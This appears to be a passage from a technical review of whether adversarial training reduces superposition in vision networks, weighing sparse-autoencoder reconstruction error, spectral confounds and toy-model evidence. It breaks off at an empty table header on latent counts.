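If two networks have the same number of features and the same overlap, the one whose features occur together more often can still have lower error at the same k. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when k is below the true number of active features, a trained SAE can reconstruct better than one with the true feature directions, because its latents mix features. For example, suppose two features at right angles are always active together with strength 1. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with strength 1.41, reconstructs their sum exactly.

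The effect of overlap has been easier to isolate in synthetic data, where researchers choose the feature directions and how often each feature is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measure superposition by finding each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and averaging over all N features:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \ne i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

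Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of ViT-B/16's residual stream, with about 34 active at a time. This gives ρ ≈ 0.15. SAEs explained less of the variance as overlap increased, which supports the argument about crowded directions. The exception was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It used the overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. Gorton and Lewis used ordinary Top-K encoders, so this exception does not affect their result.

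Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the amount of superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs whose width and L0 matched those numbers. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Colin and colleagues' SAEs explain about as much variance on standard ViTs as these SAEs did on data with 32 features per dimension. Top-K recovered the features almost perfectly in one version of the data, so the outcome depends on the type of SAE and on how the features are distributed.

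Some superposition adds nothing to an SAE's reconstruction error. In an antipodal arrangement, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues show that a decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, whereas the best linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly with k = 1, so the error is zero even though the layer has two features per dimension.

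### Superposition in toy models

Toy models allow a more direct test because their weights contain the feature directions. Gorton and Lewis used a small network in which 100 input features pass through 20 hidden units, and the network tries to reproduce them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad \text{features per dimension} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the columns' squared lengths. A feature that the network has learned has a column of length about one, and a feature that it ignores has a column near zero. Twenty learned features therefore give a value of 1, and all hundred give 5. Values above 1 indicate superposition. (The paper's formula divides by n, its symbol for the 100 features, but the values it discusses require division by the 20 hidden units.)

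Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.1. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. To find these perturbations, they added a little noise and took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs.

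Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks at the same settings on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable to attack and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined more closely, average interference between different features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. They suggest that standard training reduces interference on average, while adversarial training has to reduce it in the worst case.

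Both measures also fall if the columns only become shorter. If all 100 columns shrink from length 1 to 0.9, features per dimension drops from 5 to 4.05 and the interference between any two features drops by 19%, but the network still stores 100 features at the same angles. Adversarial training favours smaller weights because they pass on less of a perturbation. Robust and standard networks trained at the same sparsity had very similar arrangements of features, which fits this explanation. Bereska and colleagues also criticise the measure for depending on the scale of the weights. Cosine similarities between the columns would show whether the angles changed.

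The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others. If so, adversarial training can make a network more robust by rearranging its features, without reducing their number.

Training time is another possible confound. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models with 20 features and 20 hidden units, which leaves room for every feature. In the first run, 8% of the features still appeared to be in superposition when sparsity (the probability that a feature is absent) was 0.95, and 82% did at 0.99, because the models had not trained for long enough. Gorton and Lewis trained their robust networks for 150,000 steps and mention that adversarial training usually runs longer than standard training, but they do not give the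 number of steps for their standard networks. Their sparsity never exceeded 0.9, so this problem may not have affected their networks much.

Gorton and Lewis report no SAE errors for these toy networks. Training Top-K SAEs on the 20 hidden units of each network would take little compute, and it would test whether reconstruction error rises with the number of features per dimension, since both quantities would be known.

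### Which features a robust network drops

Elimadi's toy-model study counts features, which helps distinguish dropping them from shrinking them. It uses the same kind of network and treats a feature as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. At sparsity levels of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, the robust network dropped more features than the standard one. Elimadi attributes this to adversarial training making a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition.

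To see which features the robust network drops, Elimadi divided the 100 features into 30 robust and 70 non-robust ones. All 100 appeared equally often, but Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels. The standard network kept every feature at sparsity levels 0.88 and 0.90.

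The result follows almost directly from these amplitudes. The attack can change the input by a tenth of its average length, or about 0.9 to 1.4 at these sparsity levels. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2. If the network ignores such a feature, its squared error rises by at most 0.2² = 0.04 when the feature is present. If the network stores it faithfully, an attacker can raise its output by 0.9, which adds about 0.8 to the squared error. An attacker can do the same to a robust feature, but ignoring that feature could increase the squared error by as much as 36.

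The non-robust features are fragile because their amplitude is low, which also makes them about 900 times less important to the loss. In real images, a feature can be both fragile and important, as Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed. Elimadi's experiment does not show whether adversarial training would drop such a feature. Giving some fragile features a larger weight in the loss, without changing their amplitude, would test this.

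Low importance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because at the two highest sparsity levels the standard network had the same unimportant features and kept all of them. Adversarial training therefore did make the difference. It is less clear how strongly the standard network kept them. A column of length 0.02 counts as kept, although it adds only 0.0004 to the sum of squared lengths, compared with 1 for a fully learned feature. A histogram of column lengths would show how strongly the features were kept.

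Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the robust network consistently drops more features in that range. At 0.7 and below, both networks drop most features, and at 0.98 and above, both keep all of them. Features in real networks may be sparser than this range. In an SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 32, the average latent is active on 0.26% of tokens, a sparsity of 0.997. If a ViT's features are that sparse, the toy model gives little reason to expect adversarial training to remove any except those much weaker than the others.

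Elimadi adds that the dropped features interfere more with the others. The kept features have a total overlap near −1, as they would if each had one partner in the opposite direction, while the dropped ones range from 0 to 2. But the calculation first rescales all columns to length one, which for a column shorter than 0.01 magnifies whatever direction happened to remain after training. A dropped feature's overlap is therefore weak evidence about why the network dropped it.

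Feature dropping would also barely change an SAE's error in this experiment. At a sparsity of 0.90, an average input contains three robust and seven non-robust features. If all the columns have length one, the robust features contribute 3 × 36 = 108 units of squared length and the non-robust ones 7 × 0.04 = 0.28, about 0.26% of the total. The robust network has three active features instead of ten, but an SAE on the standard network could omit the other seven with almost no increase in error. Dropping can explain a visibly lower error in a ViT only if non-robust features make up a substantial part of its activations.

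### Counting features by how evenly latents are used

Bereska and colleagues tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition with their count of effective features, F, which is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' activation shares. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

$$H = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.25\ln 4 + 0.25\ln 4 \approx 1.04, \qquad F = e^{H} \approx 2.83$$

Bereska and colleagues divide F by N, the number of neurons in the layer, and say that the layer is in superposition when F/N is above 1.

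They also checked the count against toy models, a test that nobody in this debate appears to have run for reconstruction error. They trained SAEs on 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and five hidden units. The values calculated from the SAE latents correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights.

The adversarial experiments used small networks trained on between two and ten classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Adversarial training reduced the count by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but raised it by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks. The effect also depended on network width. With eight hidden units, adversarial training lowered the count for every task, while with 512 it raised the count even on ten-class tasks. The fourfold increase in the deep layers of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 likewise disappeared when the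 network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues explain this by comparing the demands of the task with the capacity of the network. In what they call the abundance regime, a network has spare capacity and can become robust by adding features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, a network already needs all its capacity and has to become robust with fewer features. For ResNet-18, they suggest that the early layers lose features because they process low-level patterns that are easy to exploit with small perturbations, while the deep layers can safely add features because they represent more meaningful properties.

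The account fits the overall trends, but it provides no way to calculate the ratio of demand to capacity in advance, so either an increase or a decrease in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet would be compatible with it. Some results also don't fit. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it, and fully connected networks sometimes had lower counts with two classes than with three. The account could be tested on Awad and colleagues' seven robust ViTs, which range from Tiny to Large and perform the same task. If it is right, adversarial training should reduce the count most, or raise it least, in the smallest.

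### Why the error and the count disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | ResNet on ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten classes |
| Measure | Reconstruction error | Evenness of latent use |
| Sparsity | Top-K with k = 8, 16 and 32 | L1 penalty of 0.1 |
| Latents per channel | 8 | 4 |
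| Scale of activations | Standardised for each network | No rescaling mentioned |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Lower count in early layers, higher in deep ones |

More effective features in a deep layer need not mean more overlap, which resolves part of the conflict. F cannot exceed the number of latents, which is four times the number of channels in the ResNet experiment. If F rose fourfold in some layer, the standard network must have had at most one effective feature per channel there. By Bereska and colleagues' definition, that layer was not in superposition. The same layer of the robust network may have been in superposition, or it may also have stayed below one effective feature per channel, as it would after a fourfold increase from 0.2 to 0.8.

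The fixed L1 penalty is another possible source of disagreement, because it may have inflated the count on longer activation vectors. If the vectors are c times as long, the squared error grows by a factor of c² but the L1 term only by c, so a penalty coefficient of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.1/c on the shorter vectors. On a simple logic task, Bereska and colleagues found that the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the coefficient was 0.1 or more. At 0.01 it kept rising, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into several latents. Making the vectors ten times as long would have the same effect as lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01.

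Gorton and Lewis standardised their activations because networks trained with different attack sizes had what they described as slightly different distributions. This suggests that scale alone would not produce a fourfold change, at least in their networks. Nobody has reported the lengths of the activation vectors for the CIFAR-10 networks. The effect disappears in narrow networks, but this does not rule out scale, because a vector with fewer channels is shorter if the typical size of each coordinate stays the same.

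The dataset could explain the rest. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a network of similar size has less spare capacity. Under the capacity account, adversarial training would be more likely to remove features on ImageNet, which agrees with how Gorton and Lewis interpret their errors. Gorton and Lewis also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the standardised activations. Calculating F from those SAEs would show whether the count and the error disagree on the same networks.

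Shi and colleagues review both results and think that untested confounds limit the use of reconstruction error as a proxy for feature overlap. They also caution that the entropy count depends on the latents an SAE learns, which may not match the network's own features. In their view, the controlled experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but it is still unclear how much this link matters in ordinary deep networks.

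### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying a network's final classifier, where each class has a known direction. They trained small ViTs (12 layers, 384-dimensional tokens) from scratch and inserted a linear layer of m units before the classifier. When m is smaller than the number of classes, the class directions must overlap. None of these ViTs was adversarially trained, so the experiment tests only whether superposition causes vulnerability.

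For an attack that turns class s into class t, they calculated two profiles with one entry for each class c:

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

Here w_c is the direction of class c in the narrow layer, z_c is its score, and δ is the perturbation that PGD found. The first profile depends only on the overlaps between class directions. The second gives the amount by which the perturbation pushes each class's score up or down, to a first approximation. If attacks exploit interference, the two profiles should be similar even for classes other than s and t, which Stevinson and colleagues left out of the correlation. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with attacks of size 2/255:

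| Units in the narrow layer | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation of profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

With two units, the overlaps predict most of the attack's side effects. For example, an attack that makes the ViT mistake a truck for a car also lowers the score for horse and raises the score for ship, as the class directions predict. With ten units, the correlation between overlaps and side effects nearly vanishes. On CIFAR-100, it also falls, from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100.

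The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause of vulnerability. Reducing the mean overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 hardly changes accuracy under attack, which stays close to the 10% expected from guessing. The ViT with the least overlap keeps 15% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 20% for the ViT with the most. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack does not. The figures also show that removing most of the overlap at the classifier does not make a ViT robust. The attack may instead exploit overlaps in earlier layers, or some weakness unrelated to superposition.

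Removing superposition removed the vulnerability in their toy classifiers. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When they forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, which these results support, but they do not claim that it is necessary, and the ViT results give no sign that it is.

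Stronger weight decay also produced the effect in ViTs without a narrow layer. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The pattern was weaker in a better-trained model. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k for CIFAR-10, the class directions spread out at almost equal angles, in an order that varied between runs. Results from small ViTs trained from scratch may therefore not apply to large pre-trained ones.

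Their method could help check whether a lower SAE error in a robust ViT reflects less overlap between features. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 has 1,000 class directions in 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. The unavoidable overlap is small (the classical bound requires at least one pair to overlap by about 0.017), and standard and robust models may exceed it by different amounts. Researchers can calculate these overlaps from the classifier's weights and compare them with the errors of SAEs trained on the final CLS tokens. If the robust model had a lower error but equally large overlaps, something other than reduced overlap would have to explain the lower error, at least in that layer.

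## Other reasons a robust model may be easier to reconstruct

Adversarial training might lower an SAE's error without reducing superposition, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change that would do so. Adversarial training may concentrate the variance of the activations in fewer directions, lower the model's accuracy, make the model ignore fine detail or change the lengths of its token vectors. It may also produce activations on which SAEs happen to train better. The concentration of variance is the most serious of these alternatives, because it can lower the error even when the activations contain no sparse features.

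### What an SAE can do with principal directions alone

Principal component analysis (PCA) of rank k describes every activation vector by its coordinates along the same k directions, which are those that capture the most variance. A Top-K SAE can reproduce this with 2k latents. Its b_pre is the mean activation, and each principal direction u_j has two latents, one pointing along u_j and the other along −u_j, with encoder rows equal to the decoder directions. If a centred vector has coordinate c_j along u_j, the two pre-activations are c_j and −c_j. At most one of them is positive, so at most k of the 2k pre-activations are positive, and TopK keeps all of those.

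If k = 2 and the coordinates are 2 and −1.5, the four pre-activations are 2, −2, −1.5 and 1.5, and the SAE keeps 2 and 1.5. The latent with value 1.5 points along −u_2, so the output is 2u_1 − 1.5u_2, the same as PCA would give.

A wider SAE can do at least as well, because the encoder rows of its other latents can be zero. With λ_i for the variance along the i-th principal direction, the lowest FVU that a Top-K SAE could reach therefore satisfies

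$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{best}} \le 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i}$$

The variances are those of the activations after any normalisation. A trained SAE may not reach its lowest possible error, but the bound requires no assumption about features.

### Gaussian activations with no sparse features

Suppose now that the activations are Gaussian in 768 dimensions, with independent coordinates along the principal directions. Every direction is active on every vector, so there are no sparse features and no superposition. Let the variances fall as a power of their rank, λ_i ∝ i^(−a). *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) uses the same form for the spectra of trained networks. The bound then depends only on a and k:

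| k | FVU bound, a = 1.0 | FVU bound, a = 1.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 37% |

At k = 32 the bound drops by more than a third, even though neither set of activations has any superposition. The bound drops at all three values of k that Gorton and Lewis used, so the fact that their result holds across k is not evidence against this explanation.

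A smaller bound for one model does not prove that its SAE will have the lower error, because an SAE can beat PCA. An SAE with 1,536 latents, one for each sign of the 768 principal directions, can keep the 32 largest coordinates of each vector instead of always the first 32. This lowers the FVU to about 0.34 for a = 1.0 and 0.20 for a = 1.2, which slightly widens the relative gap.

### Spectra of robust vision networks

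The best evidence that adversarial training steepens the spectrum of vision networks comes from a neuroscience study, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022). They compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, taking the robust versions from Salman and colleagues' collection, which also supplied Gorton and Lewis's networks. Across the layers of both architectures, the robust network's variances fell slightly faster than the standard network's.

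Kong and colleagues had a reason to expect this that does not involve superposition. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, tiny changes in the input can produce very large changes in a system's response if the variances of its responses fall too slowly (an exponent below 1). The robust networks had higher exponents, but they were still far below 1, which is consistent with attacks still being able to fool these networks.

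Two details limit how far this applies to Gorton and Lewis's SAEs. Kong and colleagues fitted the exponent to components 10 to 999, and no layer of ResNet-18 outputs more than 512 channels, so their spectra must combine several image positions, whereas an SAE processes one position at a time. The link is also weak when architectures are mixed. Across 40 networks, robustness correlated with the exponent at only 0.36, and the result changed with the method for choosing the layer, though within an architecture the robust version usually had the higher exponent.

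Results from other measures also suggest that a robust model may be easier to reconstruct. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 an adversarially trained network spread its representations less evenly over the sphere than a standard one, which they interpret as a loss of feature diversity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that, across robust ImageNet models, the set of inputs a network assigns to a class had fewer effective dimensions the more robust the model was. However, this result concerns the dimension of a set of images rather than of activations.

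Two studies did not find a matching change in the weights. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested an earlier claim that adversarial training produces low-rank weight matrices and did not find this effect in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising the rank of the weights during adversarial training even improved robustness. In Elimadi's GPT-2 models, a decay exponent for the weights stayed almost constant, between 2.923 and 2.934, while the exponent for the activations rose. Testing the spectral explanation on a ViT therefore requires measuring the activations, which none of these studies did for the residual stream of a robust ViT.

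### What a faster decay shows

Elimadi takes the faster decay of the covariance spectrum as confirmation, independent of the SAE, that robust representations are simpler. But the bound ties the spectrum directly to the lowest error an SAE can reach, so a steeper spectrum and a lower error are not two separate pieces of evidence for cleaner features. Both would be expected if adversarial training only concentrated the variance.

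The change in GPT-2's exponent is large enough to matter. For a pure power law at k = 32, moving from the standard model's exponent of 0.807 to the most robust model's 0.838 lowers the bound by 4%, from 0.607 to 0.581, compared with a measured drop in MSE of 2.65%. This calculation is only a rough guide because a few directions dominate GPT-2's real spectrum. Its participation ratio is below 4, while a pure power law would give one close to 90.

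Across Elimadi's seven models, the SAE error correlates at 0.94 with the participation ratio and at −0.64 with the exponent, so the few directions that dominate the participation ratio may matter more for the error. Elimadi already has the eigenvalues, so computing the exact bound for each model would require only a sum.

A steep spectrum also doesn't imply good features. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained ResNet-50 with one that had random initial weights, and the untrained network's variances fell much faster. Given the bound, an SAE might reconstruct the untrained network's activations more easily, even though that network has learned nothing.

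The spectral and superposition explanations can also both be true. In Elimadi's toy models, adversarial training removed low-amplitude features. If it did the same in a ViT, the model would have fewer features and might also have less variance in its weakest directions. The steeper spectrum would then result from losing features. Measuring the spectrum alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which every feature remains and only the strengths change.

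### When the spectrum and the SAE disagree

Covariance does not show whether activations have sparse structure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each activation vector consists of a single feature, chosen at random from 768 orthogonal ones, with a random sign and a fixed strength. All directions then have equal variance, and an SAE with 1,536 latents can reconstruct every vector perfectly with k = 1. Gaussian activations with the same covariance are about as hard to reconstruct as activations can be. PCA with 32 components leaves 96% of their variance unexplained, and keeping the 32 largest coordinates of each vector leaves about 75%.

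Real networks might part in the same way, and a study of topographic ViTs offers one possible case. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed the units of a ViT-S on a grid and added a penalty to its training loss that pulls the weights of neighbouring units together. They trained three copies at each penalty strength on 100 ImageNet classes:

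| Penalty strength | Components for 95% of variance | SAE L0 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166.7 | 1,273.9 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 158.3 | 1,306.4 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 142.3 | 1,133.8 | 59.6% |

With the weak penalty, the variance became more concentrated but the SAE used more latents, the opposite of what one would expect from the spectrum alone. Ranka and colleagues conclude that L0 reflects more than the number of dimensions in use.

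This evidence is weak. L0 rose by 2.6%, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and both numbers fell under the strong penalty. Ranka and colleagues describe a Top-K SAE with k = 32, which limits L0 to 32, but the reported values are above 1,200, so they probably come from another SAE trained with an L1 penalty. A ViT-S token has only 384 coordinates, and a code with more than three times as many active latents is not usefully sparse. The study also did not use adversarial training, and it measured L0 instead of the error at a fixed k.

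Results from Huang and colleagues hint at the same disagreement in robust networks. They counted how many principal components a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. In a WideResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a diffusion model (an image generator), also training the network to match the diffusion model's internal representations raised the count from 11 to 15. Without the extra images, the same change raised it from 14 to 42. Yet on ImageNet, where they trained Top-K SAEs on robust ViTs, matching the representations lowered the SAE error. If the count also rises in those ViTs, concentration of variance cannot explain their lower error. But they report the count only for CIFAR-10, and the components needed for classification may not be the ones with the most variance, so the eigenvalues of the ViTs would be a better test.

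### Controls for the spectrum

The control that takes the least compute is to divide each SAE's FVU by the FVU of PCA with k components on the same activations, which requires only the PCA eigenvalues. If the robust model's SAE error and PCA error are both 10% lower than the standard model's, the ratio is the same for both models, and the SAE has found no more sparse structure in the robust model than in the standard one. The ratio is imperfect because an SAE chooses its latents separately for each vector while PCA always uses the same directions, and the SAE's gain from this choice also depends on the spectrum.

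Gaussian surrogates avoid this. For each model, the researcher computes the mean μ, the principal directions U and the variances Λ of the prepared activations, and then draws artificial vectors

$$y = \mu + U \Lambda^{1/2} g$$

where g contains 768 independent standard normal numbers. These vectors have the same spectrum as the real activations but no sparse features. An SAE with the same width, k and training schedule then gives the error that the spectrum alone would produce. (If the real vectors all have the same length, the surrogates should be rescaled to it too, and their spectrum checked again.)

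Suppose the real FVU is 0.29 for a standard ViT and 0.25 for a robust one. If the surrogates' FVUs are 0.44 and 0.38, the real error is 66% of the surrogate error for both models, and the spectrum is enough to explain the gap. If both surrogates have an FVU of 0.44, the real error is 66% of the surrogate error for the standard model but 57% for the robust one, so something other than the spectrum must be responsible. Less overlap could explain it, but so could having fewer features active at a time.

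Whitening removes the difference in spectra by dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. Both models then have equal variance in every direction and a PCA error of 0.958 at k = 32, so any remaining gap between their SAEs must come from structure that the covariance does not contain. However, a direction with 1% of the largest standard deviation now counts as much as the direction with the largest, so the SAE may use many latents to represent noise. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing limits this effect.

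A gap that disappears after whitening could still be partly due to superposition, because whitening changes the angles between features. For example, two features 60° apart in a plane, with equal strengths and independent activations, end up at right angles. Whitening therefore removes overlap as well as flattening the spectrum when there are no more features than dimensions, but some overlap must remain when there are more.

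A gentler variant is based on work by Canatar and colleagues, who studied why robust and standard networks predict recordings from the visual cortex differently. They combined the eigenvalues of one network with the eigenvectors of the other and recalculated the prediction error. For the earliest visual area, the robust network's eigenvectors gave better predictions at every stage, while the eigenvalues mattered only in the later stages. For SAEs, a researcher could rescale the standard model's principal coordinates until their variances match the robust model's, then train a new SAE on the result. If its FVU drops to the robust model's level, the spectrum is enough to produce the gap. The rescaling also changes the angles between features, but when the two spectra are similar, it changes them much less than whitening does.

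### Lower accuracy and lost detail

A network that misclassifies more images may represent less about them. Shorter training can have a similar effect. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) followed a ViT over 100 epochs and found that the effective rank of its representations, a measure of how many directions they use, generally rose. A robust model might therefore have a steeper spectrum only because it has learned less than its standard counterpart.

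The best evidence against lower accuracy as the cause comes from Huang and colleagues' SAEs for adversarially trained ViTs. All the models are ViT-B/16, start from the public DINOv3 weights and train on ImageNet against attacks of size 4/255. Plain adversarial training gave 73.8% clean accuracy and 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding four million generated images raised these to 74.7% and 54.9%, and also matching the diffusion model's representations raised them further, to 76.9% and 55.5%. The SAE error fell with these additions at k = 8, 16 and 32, but it should have risen if lower accuracy made robust models easier to reconstruct.

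The experiment compares robust models only with one another, so it does not show that any of them is easier to reconstruct than a standard ViT. Their accuracies also span only about three points, and both additions may have changed the activations in ways unrelated to robustness. Fine-tuning the same DINOv3 weights on ImageNet without attacks would provide a standard model for comparison.

If an early checkpoint of a standard model has the same accuracy as the robust model but a higher SAE error, then accuracy doesn't explain the difference in error. A low error is harder to interpret, because an early checkpoint differs from a fully trained robust model in more than accuracy.

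More specifically, a robust model may be easier to reconstruct because it represents less fine detail. Kong and colleagues showed their networks striped patches of varying fineness and found that fewer units in the robust networks responded most strongly to the finest stripes, though many still did. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that adversarial training biases convolutional networks towards the coarse structure that remains in a low-rank approximation of an image. In its example, a robust ResNet-50 makes better predictions than a standard one from a rank-10 version of an image.

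If a robust ViT discards the texture of fur or grass, each patch vector contains less information, and 32 latents can capture a larger share of it. The remaining features could still overlap as much as they do in a standard ViT. Researchers could test this by training a standard ViT on blurred images and comparing its SAE error with the robust model's. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on blurred images, which could be used for a first test. If blur alone closes most of the gap in SAE error between standard and robust models, resistance to attacks is not needed to explain it.

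### Vector lengths and outlier tokens

Standardising the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, would still leave a ViT's high-norm tokens longer than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large models develop such tokens during training. These tokens affect the spectrum as well as the SAE error. If a few very long vectors point in similar directions, they create very large variances along one or two principal components, and the PCA error falls.

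Adversarial training may alter these tokens. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) compared the largest activations of clean and attacked images in large ViTs and found that attacks changed them, clearly in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 and less so in DeiT-III. A model trained to resist attacks might learn to keep these activations stable, shrink them or stop producing them. Since SAEs reconstruct outliers unusually well, removing them would raise the overall FVU, which could hide a real improvement on ordinary patches.

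Studies sometimes disagree about which models have outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes a separate cluster of long tokens in OpenCLIP-B, a long tail in DeiT3-S and almost no tail in DINOv2-B. Ro and colleagues, however, identified outliers in DINOv2-B, so the answer depends partly on the threshold for calling a token an outlier. Researchers who compare errors on ordinary patches alone should recompute the spectra and surrogates on the same patches. If the gap in error disappears on those patches, outliers were the cause.

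### SAEs that train more easily

The two SAEs might also differ in how close they get to their best possible error, even though Elimadi gave every SAE the same 73,242 updates. Gradient descent generally fits directions with high variance first, so an SAE trained on activations with a steep spectrum may get near its final error sooner.

Doubling the training time for both SAEs is a simple way to check whether unfinished training explains part of the gap in reconstruction error. It does if the error then falls further for the standard model than for the robust one.

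Refitting the latents' strengths, or selecting the latents by matching pursuit, tests how much the encoder contributes to the reconstruction gap between the robust and standard models. If the gap shrinks, the robust model's advantage was partly that its activations are easier to encode. Less overlap between features would make them easier to encode, so this result would not count against superposition as an explanation, whereas a gap caused by unfinished training would.

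## Using the autoencoder on attacked and corrupted images

The comparisons so far used clean images. If attacks work by exploiting interference between features, their effect should also be visible in the latents, and researchers can look for it with SAEs they have already trained. However, Top-K fixes the number of active latents, so an attack cannot increase it. An SAE trained on clean images may also behave unpredictably on attacked ones.

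### Three versions of each image

The comparison needs a clean held-out image and two altered copies. The first copy comes from a PGD attack on the original network, without the SAE inserted. The second has random noise that moves every colour value up or down by ε, which shows the effect of a change of that size that isn't designed to fool the network. All three images go through the network and the frozen SAE, with activations normalised using the mean and scale of the clean training data. Recording which attacks changed the predicted label is useful because successful and failed attacks may affect the latents differently.

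For the error on a single vector, Chatzoudis and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{FVU}(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

where μ is the mean of the SAE's training activations. Keeping μ fixed puts the clean and attacked vectors on the same scale.

Two other measures compare the sparse codes z and z′ of the clean and altered versions of a token. If A and B are their sets of active latents, then

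$$\mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{cosine} = \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between two sets of active latents can differ widely from the cosine similarity between their activation vectors. Suppose k = 32 and an attack replaces eight latents of strength 0.5 with eight others of the same strength, while the remaining 24 stay at strength 2. The Jaccard similarity is 24/40 = 0.6, but the cosine similarity is 0.98 because the replaced latents were weak. Reporting both avoids mistaking a large turnover of weak latents for no change. The Jaccard similarity between two different clean images of the same class is a useful baseline.

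### Counting active latents

Suppose a clean token has pre-activations of 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.2, and an attack raises the last two to 3 and 2.5. A Top-K SAE with k = 2 keeps the 5 and the 4 in both cases, so the number of active latents and their identities stay the same. The added activity appears only in the reconstruction error. If the four directions are at right angles, the unexplained share of the squared length rises from 0.7% to 27%.

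With a fixed threshold of 2, the clean token would have two active latents and the attacked token would have four. BatchTopK SAEs use such a threshold after training, and it has to be estimated from clean images. Applying the batch rule to a batch of attacked images would force the average number of active latents per token back to k and hide the increase.

An SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary between images. An ordinary Top-K SAE fixes that number, but the researcher can still measure the reconstruction error and how many active latents are replaced by others when an image is attacked or corrupted.

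### Latent counts in a ResNet

Gorton and Lewis expected attacks to activate more features, since an attacker can reach each feature through interference and then use it to disturb features in later layers. They counted active latents on 100,000 images per condition, comparing clean images with PGD and with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
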